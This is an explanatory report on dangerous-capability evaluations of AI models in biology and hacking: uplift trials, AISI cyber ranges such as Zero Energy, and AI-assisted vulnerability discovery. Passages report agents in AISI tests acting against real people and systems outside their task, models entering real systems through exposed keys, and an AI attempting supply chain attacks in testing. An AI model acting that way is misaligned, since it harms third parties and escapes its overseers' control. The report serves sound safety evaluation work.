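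LabBench and BioBasicsBench test ordinary science rather than misuse, and LabBench draws on research where nobody yet knows the answer. Someone following an established method would face fewer decisions without a known answer, at least until something went wrong. They would then have to decide which of several explanations to test first, and the LabBench results suggest that an agent's advice would be less dependable for that decision.

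### Why agents do better at design

Agents do best when they can tell whether they have succeeded. A program either runs or produces an error message, and software can check a DNA design against fixed rules, so the agent can keep revising until the result passes. Choosing an experiment has no such check. The agent has to decide which evidence matters and commit to a choice before seeing the result, and a wrong choice may waste weeks of work and scarce material. A LabBench agent also has to find the relevant details and possible explanations in a set of records, whereas a written exam supplies them.

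The difference may partly reflect test design. Tests with automatic checks tend to contain clearly specified problems. Open-ended problems need rubrics, which can penalise a reasonable answer that the rubric's writers did not expect. Some newer tests avoid this by asking for judgements that an experiment can confirm or refute. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one from OpenAI, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics, so the model cannot have read them, but the sample is again very small.

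### How scientists use AI

Surveys of working scientists broadly fit the test results. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), draws on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed used some form of AI every day, unlike the virologists SecureBio questioned after its exam. Respondents to the *AI in Science* survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week. They used language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing papers, and specialised models for predictions in their own fields.

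Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. This does not prove that AI is bad at choosing experiments, because faster analysis and writing would leave laboratory work as the slowest stage even if every choice were perfect. But a longer list of hypotheses makes it more important to choose well among them.

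Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, found that they followed up on the output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request called for greater scientific expertise. Someone without that expertise would be less able to spot the answers that needed checking.

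Both studies come largely from companies that sell AI. The Google survey also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users, and it relied on scientists' own estimates of how much time they saved.

### Coding agents and specialised biology software

Specialised biology models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, often take technical skill to run. Biosecurity researchers used to treat them as a separate risk from chatbots. Chatbots might give novices more knowledge, while specialised tools might let experts design something more dangerous. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research group GovAI, argues that agents are eroding this distinction. An agent that writes code can operate a specialised tool for someone who could not, and can help an expert try many more designs.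 It may also help people modify such tools or build new ones.

In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an agent tries to recreate a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards recovered between 77.9% and 106.6% depending on the task, sometimes outperforming the original. Recreating a tool from a detailed paper is easier than inventing one, but it used to require a skilled programmer.

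The evidence on inexperienced users is thinner. In GovAI's own small case study, an author with no background in biology used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard on a public biology model. But that author had worked as an AI engineer, and the study had no control group to show how much the agent helped. Righetti and colleagues think the resulting model poses little risk because better ones were already public. RAND tested seven agents on choosing suitable biology tools and studied in detail how they worked with two of those tools. It identified technical barriers to agents running such tools on their own.

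Data may be a harder limit than programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public collection of protein structures used to train it took decades of laboratory work and cost around $12 billion. If a harmful tool needed measurements that nobody had made, a better coding agent could not supply them. Righetti and colleagues think this constraint may be strong but are unsure how widely it applies. Some narrow tasks may need little data, and agents could gather results scattered across published papers.

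## Hacking tasks and simulated company networks

Biology agents did best where they could check their own work, and hacking gives agents that kind of feedback at almost every step. For example, an agent can see whether a program crashed or a login worked. Evaluators can also build a realistic target, let a model attack it, then reset it and repeat the test. They can't do the same with a dangerous virus, so cybersecurity tests come closer than biology tests to measuring the harmful act.

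Evaluators mainly use two kinds of hacking test. Short tasks each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built both.

### Short tasks

Many short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format that security professionals also use in competitions. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. Grading is simple because the evaluator only has to check whether the model returned the right text.

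AISI sorts its hacking challenges into four levels by the experience a person would need. A technical person with no security training could solve the easiest. The next two levels suit apprentices and practitioners, and the hardest require an expert, typically with at least ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025, and in 2024 the best models could barely manage the beginner ones.

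These scores depend on how long the model may keep trying. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the two harder levels and 2.5 million on the two easier ones. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and an agent uses them up as it runs commands, reads the results and plans its next step.

### How to compute a time horizon

"Expert" is a coarse label, so AISI also measures each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it can complete at a stated success rate. Computing a time horizon takes three steps.

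1. Evaluators give every task a length. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. They run the model on every task and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve to the success rates, which normally fall as tasks get longer, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 80% or 50%.

A common choice of curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

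where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t minutes, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. For an invented model with h = 64 and b = 1, the curve gives these values.

| Expert time | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 16 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If success fell more steeply, with b = 2, the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes and the 50% horizon would still be 64. Two reports can therefore give very different horizons for the same model if they use different success rates.

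AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to those in AISI's collection. The model itself may take more or less than 16 minutes. The 80% is an average, so the model might solve some 16-minute tasks every time and others never. The estimate applies only to self-contained tasks, in which the evaluator has already picked out the system to attack.

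The limit of 2.5 million tokens is low compared with the up to 100 million that AISI allows on its cyber ranges, where it finds that the newest models benefit most from the larger limit. AISI keeps the lower limit for measuring time horizons partly so that it can compare models over time. In February 2026, it used these comparisons to estimate that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months.

The limit also keeps the calculation possible. When a model almost never fails, its curve doesn't slope down, so nobody can tell where it would cross 80%. Only six tasks in the collection take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

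Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of all eight-to-twelve-hour tasks would still have a one-in-20 chance of solving all six if they were picked at random. Repeating the same six tasks doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks. AISI also has few human timings for these six, so their lengths are uncertain.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

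A real attack on a company usually takes dozens of linked steps on several machines, while a short challenge tests one skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved to custom-built ranges because public challenges were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

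Over 32 steps, small gains in reliability add up to a large difference. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. In practice, steps vary widely in difficulty and a model can recover from mistakes, but the arithmetic shows how a model can go from usually failing to usually finishing without a dramatic improvement in any one skill.

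The samples are too small for fine comparisons. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides stronger evidence of improvement. It concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first checkpoint never completed it, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so.

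Other organisations may count successes differently. AISI reports the share of single attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts works. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts would have a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) of succeeding at least once in 16. OpenAI's rule is appropriate when an attacker can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. The single-attempt rate may matter more against an alert defender, since a failed attempt could reveal the attacker.

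Other simulated attacks were harder. CyScenarioBench is a set of end-to-end scenarios from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, and it also counts only complete successes. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7%.

The first two AISI ranges were easy targets in important ways. Both simulated small networks that the attacker already had access to, and The Last Ones contained a route that AISI had planted for the model to find. Neither had defenders, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

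### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulated the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. The network had separate corporate, management and research areas, and standard protections such as encrypted internal traffic and automated security software on individual machines. AISI did not deliberately include a way for attackers to get through, so nobody knew in advance whether an attack could succeed.

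The models received one objective, to take administrative control of the research area, and no advice on how to do it. They began with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

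| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A useful comparison would be with human experts attacking the same network. AISI could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones.

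AISI observed the models forming hypotheses about how the defended systems worked, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and described it as "original and experimental security research". Agents did much worse at choosing experiments in LabBench. The difference may be that a hacking agent loses only minutes when it makes a poor choice.

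GPT-6.2 Astra defeated the Zero Energy network in all twelve attempts, which shows that it could do so reliably. This is much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could defeat, because AISI tested it on only one hardened design. A company with different weaknesses might be easier or much harder to attack, and more runs on Zero Energy would not show which.

The results show a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models under the same conditions. However, AISI notes that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

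### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the public versions behave differently. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also told *The Guardian* that it had launched Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra checks on people who wanted broader access. Members of the public could not simply repeat the Zero Energy test with the ordinary product, but someone who got past the safeguards or stole the model would face fewer obstacles.

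A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, because they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI describes this as assumed compromise, meaning that the test resembled an attack by someone who already had a foothold inside the company. An outside attacker would first have to break in, and could fail at that step. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

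The simulation had no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. Automated protection was running, but AISI had turned off one built-in Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual for a network today, according to Zorz. It also had no real users or accumulated old equipment. A larger, messier network would give an attacker more possible ways in, but would also take longer to navigate.

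The task was made harder because the models had no internet access and no human to advise them. AISI did not try every way of improving their performance, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a skilled human partner could all improve the results.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, if the model meets either of two criteria. The first is that, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI believes Zero Energy supports OpenAI's Critical rating for the Astra models, particularly on the second criterion.

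How much support it gives depends on what counts as hardened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because a network can follow good security practice and still be easier to attack than the hardest targets another tester can build, especially when nobody is monitoring it and the attacker starts inside.

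### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which, as its title suggests, treats them as a reason for organisations to act. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's chief points. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's own security standards. It did not consider the test proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

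The NCSC advised organisations to disconnect any system that does not need to be online, and to install security updates on the rest within hours rather than days. It also warned that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. Part of its reasoning was that open-weight models would probably reach comparable ability during 2027, and safeguards at a few companies would then no longer restrict who could use it.

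This advice holds even on a less alarming reading of Zero Energy. Weakly defended companies resemble The Last Ones more than Zero Energy, and models could already complete The Last Ones in April. The NCSC believes that attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable. But detection only helps organisations that can react in time, and many organisations with the weakest defences may have nobody watching at night or at weekends.

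### Flaws in real software

Results on simulated networks don't show whether models can do the same to software that people actually use. The dispute over this began with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered so dangerous that it launched Project Glasswing. The project gave selected companies access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws in important software. Critics replied that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many tests, and that no cyber catastrophe had followed.

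Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June 2026 and found that the two sides were often discussing different things. An attacker needs to discover a flaw and then write an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both abilities, but the evidence was stronger for one than for the other.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploits.

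Part of the disagreement arose because evaluators tested two versions of Mythos Preview under the same name. The early checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the one that Glasswing companies received was much stronger. AISI found the same pattern on The Last Ones, which GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint each finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer checkpoint finished in 6. The best models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid differences between them.

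The most useful newer benchmarks use flaws from real software. ExploitBench, for example, has 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to exploit it with the standard protections switched on, so the benchmark tests exploitation but not discovery. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra reached 100%. The model also found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself, which is stronger evidence because nobody had told it where to look.

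### Did Mythos find more flaws, or did people look harder?

The main evidence that models help find vulnerabilities is a surge in the number reported. Epoch AI counted the more serious ones disclosed by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* refers to thousands of serious vulnerabilities found by Mythos.

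Such counts can rise because the model is better or because more searching was done. If the number of flaws found is roughly proportional to spending on searching, then spending 3.6 times as much would explain the whole increase in May without any improvement in the model. Project Glasswing did pay for a great deal of extra searching. A proper comparison would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget and code, but Epoch AI found no suitable public benchmark of this kind.

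Reports from companies that used the model were mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Anthropic had chosen these companies as partners, and none ran a controlled comparison. Their reports are still informative because the companies know their own software and had to check the flaws before fixing them.

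The sceptics' best example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Another possibility is that curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, had few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

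In a related argument, the security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Still, a patient attacker could have a cheap model examine a large program piece by piece, and might then need the stronger model only to check and exploit what the cheap one flagged.

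Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms could save experts a lot of time. Suppose two models each find ten real flaws, but one also raises 90 false alarms and the other raises ten. If an expert needs an hour to check each report, checking the first model's reports takes 100 hours and checking the second's takes 20. A model that can write a working exploit can often do this check itself, since the exploit proves that the flaw is real.

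Whether Mythos Preview was exceptional matters less now that GPT-6 Astra has shown comparable abilities. RUSI, a British defence think tank, had already argued that Mythos Preview belonged to a class of models that would spread, and pointed to similar work at OpenAI and at China's 360 Digital Security Group. By November 2026 the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Officials attributed the faster discovery and repair partly to AI, and said they had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

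That absence does not show that the flaws were harmless. Companies fixed many of them before any attacker could use them, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The statistics also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Even after a fix is public, attackers can still exploit the flaw until every user has installed the update.

### Unplanned attacks on real systems

Some of the most direct evidence about real networks came from accidents. Besides the intrusion at Hugging Face, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords or keys.

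AISI gave agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

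These cases show that models can get into real organisations' systems without a person directing each step. But they can't be used to estimate how often models would succeed, because nobody chose the targets in advance or counted the failures. They also provide little evidence about hardened targets, because an exposed password lets an attacker avoid many of the defences that Zero Energy was meant to test.

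In a short, authorised exercise, AISI also used leading models and coding agents to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems, and found some. Methods in which people did more of the work gave clearer and more useful results. This suggests that skilled human guidance still helped on a real and complicated system, although this was a case study and AISI did not measure a success rate.

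### Active defenders

No published test has shown a model reliably compromising a well-run company network while a security team tries to stop it. The team can notice unusual behaviour, cut off an affected machine, change passwords and look for other signs of the intruder. These responses may make an attack fail partway through, even if the same method works every time on a network with no active defenders.

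Speed would matter much more against such a team. As an illustration, if the defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, would finish before being shut out about 1% of the time. That would rise to about 20% for an attack lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 57% for the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. Both models solved the undefended range in every completed run, so their success rates don't show this difference, which could be large in practice. The model might also behave more cautiously if it knew someone was watching, which would probably slow it down.

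Models may be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other hacking skills. In Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%. These results come from one company's tests of two models, but they fit the NCSC's expectation that defenders could detect such attacks.

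Some newer ranges, such as those described in Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, run an attacking AI and a defending AI at the same time. The paper argues that static tests have become too predictable, with advanced models succeeding more than 75% of the time, and that they cannot measure how well a model would do against a defender that reacts at machine speed. Alias Robotics sells security products, so it has an interest in promoting automated defence.

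Real defenders will not always have such help. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A company that lets an AI agent shut down machines or block accounts risks interrupting its own business if the agent makes a mistake, while a failed attempt usually does an attacker little harm. The NCSC has reported more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that used new weaknesses.

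After breaking into a network, an attacker still has to do more to cause serious harm. Zero Energy ended when the model gained control of the research area, so it did not test whether a model could keep its access for weeks, steal a large amount of data unnoticed or disrupt a company's work. Cooling Tower comes closer to testing physical damage, but it is a simulation without defenders, and the best published result is 3 successes in 10 attempts.

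AISI's tests also did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, as Zorz notes. An experienced intruder might supply the caution that a model lacks, while a beginner might only need to choose a target and pay for the computing time. The published range results cannot show which of the two would gain more.

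## Trials of AI help with biology problems on a computer

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, give them the same tasks, and let one group use language models while the other has only the internet. If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average scores is an estimate of the uplift. In the trials below, participants answered questions, wrote programs or drafted plans without handling biological material.

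Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, such as patience or skill at searching the web. Alternatively, each person can do some tasks with a model and some without. This cancels out differences in ability, but people may learn something from a model and use it on a later task without one, which would make the model look less useful than it was.

Small groups can also differ by luck. If individual scores have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between groups of n₁ and n₂ people is

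SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Suppose s is 20 percentage points. With ten people in each group, the standard error is about 9 points, so the real effect could easily be 18 points higher or lower than the measured one. With 100 in each group, the margin is less than 6 points. Most groups in this section had closer to ten people than 100.

### Two trials from 2024

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answer questions about planning a biological attack. Some people in each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Graders scored the answers for accuracy and completeness on ten-point scales. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for the biologists and 0.41 points higher for the students. None of these differences was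 statistically significant.

A trial of this size could easily have missed a real effect. If scores had a standard deviation of two points (an assumed figure) and each group had 25 people, a true gain of 0.88 points would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran a similar exercise for RAND, in which 36 people with varying expertise drafted attack plans. Participants using one model scored slightly lower than the internet group, and those using another scored slightly higher, but again neither difference was significant. The RAND participants used public versions of the models and struggled with refusals, whereas OpenAI had supplied a research version with weaker safeguards for its trial, so the two trials did not measure quite the same thing.

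### Novices with the models of 2025

Later models were much better at biology exams, and the next large trial found a clear effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The AI group could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. The control group could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

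Ten participants came from outside science and engineering, with degrees in subjects such as English and film. Over two months they answered questions from six exams, four of them SecureBio's. The other two were LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. LAB-Bench is unrelated to Gamow Labs' similarly named test.

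The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, either from SecureBio's ABC-Bench or a multi-part virology design exercise. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most exam questions to 13 hours for the virology exercise.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The odds ratio is close to the 4.7 that the UK AI Security Institute found when non-experts wrote laboratory protocols.

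The average hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology exam | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogen exam | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA pieces | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% |

People with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was the long virology exercise, where the organisers gave everyone the published paper that documented the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the hard part, finding the right source. The organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result may be weak evidence that models don't help with this kind of task.

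On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with models beat the experts' average. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% in virology and 41.3% to 31.0% on human pathogens, but trailed in molecular biology, 25.3% to 32.5%. The comparison favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions while the experts had 15 to 30. It still shows that people with no biology training could answer questions that specialists found difficult when they had a model and enough time.

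### When the model does better alone

Zhang and colleagues also had models take the tests on their own. The models often did better than the people who had access to them.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology exam | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogen exam | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

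On the molecular biology exam, someone who pasted each question into a strong model and copied its answer could have scored nearly twice as high as the participants did. The participants may have used weaker models, left out details when they described the problem, or rejected good answers.

Rejecting good answers can do a lot of damage. Suppose a model is right 49% of the time, and a novice who overrides it is right 5% of the time. If the novice overrides it at random on a share x of the questions, the expected score is

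0.49 × (1 − x) + 0.05 × x.

Overriding the model on a little over half the questions would lower the score to 25%. Even small changes hurt the score, because the exam gives no partial credit.

The participants' written accounts of their work partly support this explanation. Most (83.1%) tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking helps only if the person can recognise a mistake, which novices often can't do.

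Participants may also have misjudged why the models helped. They most often chose explaining concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% chose spotting errors. Yet correcting major errors was one of the clearest differences between the groups' responses. This finding is tentative because an AI system classified the responses, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 to 67 percentage points.

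Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups. Participants with models were right about 45% of the time when they were 100% confident, compared with 35% for the controls.

Uplift could therefore grow without new models, as people learn when to trust existing ones. Some researchers now train participants first. The bench trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before randomly assigning them to groups.

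It does not follow that the human user is unimportant, because someone planning a real project also has to work out what to ask.

People seem to have done better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, but the evidence is weak. Participants attempted only 18 of its questions, so their lead over the best model amounts to about one correct answer. Some participants also found exam questions posted online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped using the exam early.

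### How far to trust the result

All six exam results come from the same ten people, who alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. The organisers randomly assigned each of the 47 programmers to one condition. The overall figure of 4.16 therefore combines results from two study designs. About 15 people attempted each programming task, so the large gap in designing DNA pieces comes from only a handful of people in each group.

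Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Most of those who took the exams were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave the control group little reason to persist with questions that seemed hopeless. The control group's scores barely improved over time, while scores in the group with a model rose on most tests.

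The available models also changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study. Only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results.

These weaknesses make 4.16 an unreliable estimate for other people or tasks, but they cast less doubt on the main finding. Scores on the virology exam rose more than fivefold, and graders could not favour one group because they marked against a fixed answer key. Differences in motivation could explain part of a gap that large, but probably not most of it.

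### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

AI companies publish few trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists one by Anthropic and none by the other six. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

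Anthropic has since run trials with more highly trained people. In one, described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that is already in the scientific literature. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
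|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Another six biologists had only the internet, and they did significantly worse than those with Mythos Preview. In total, the trial had 28 human participants, plus five protocols that the model wrote by itself. Although the participants were trained biologists, those with the model did no better on average than the model alone, as in the study of novices.

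The comparison between models is less certain. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, though the newer model is unlikely to have been worse at biology. The participants were different, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. If such differences can shift the average by a whole critical error, they may also account for part of Mythos Preview's lead.

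No one produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. An average of 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18 means that the protocols got about 76% of the critical points right. If errors were independent, fewer than 1% of protocols would get all 18 right. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and at 1.8 about 15% of protocols would have no critical failures under the same assumption. Real errors tend to cluster, so these percentages are rough, but they show how a model can greatly improve a plan and still leave it unworkable.

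A written protocol also cannot show whether its author would have found and fixed the mistakes during an experiment. But Anthropic stresses that experts would find even a perfect protocol for this procedure hard to carry out.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. They noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. This exercise had no internet-only group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed.

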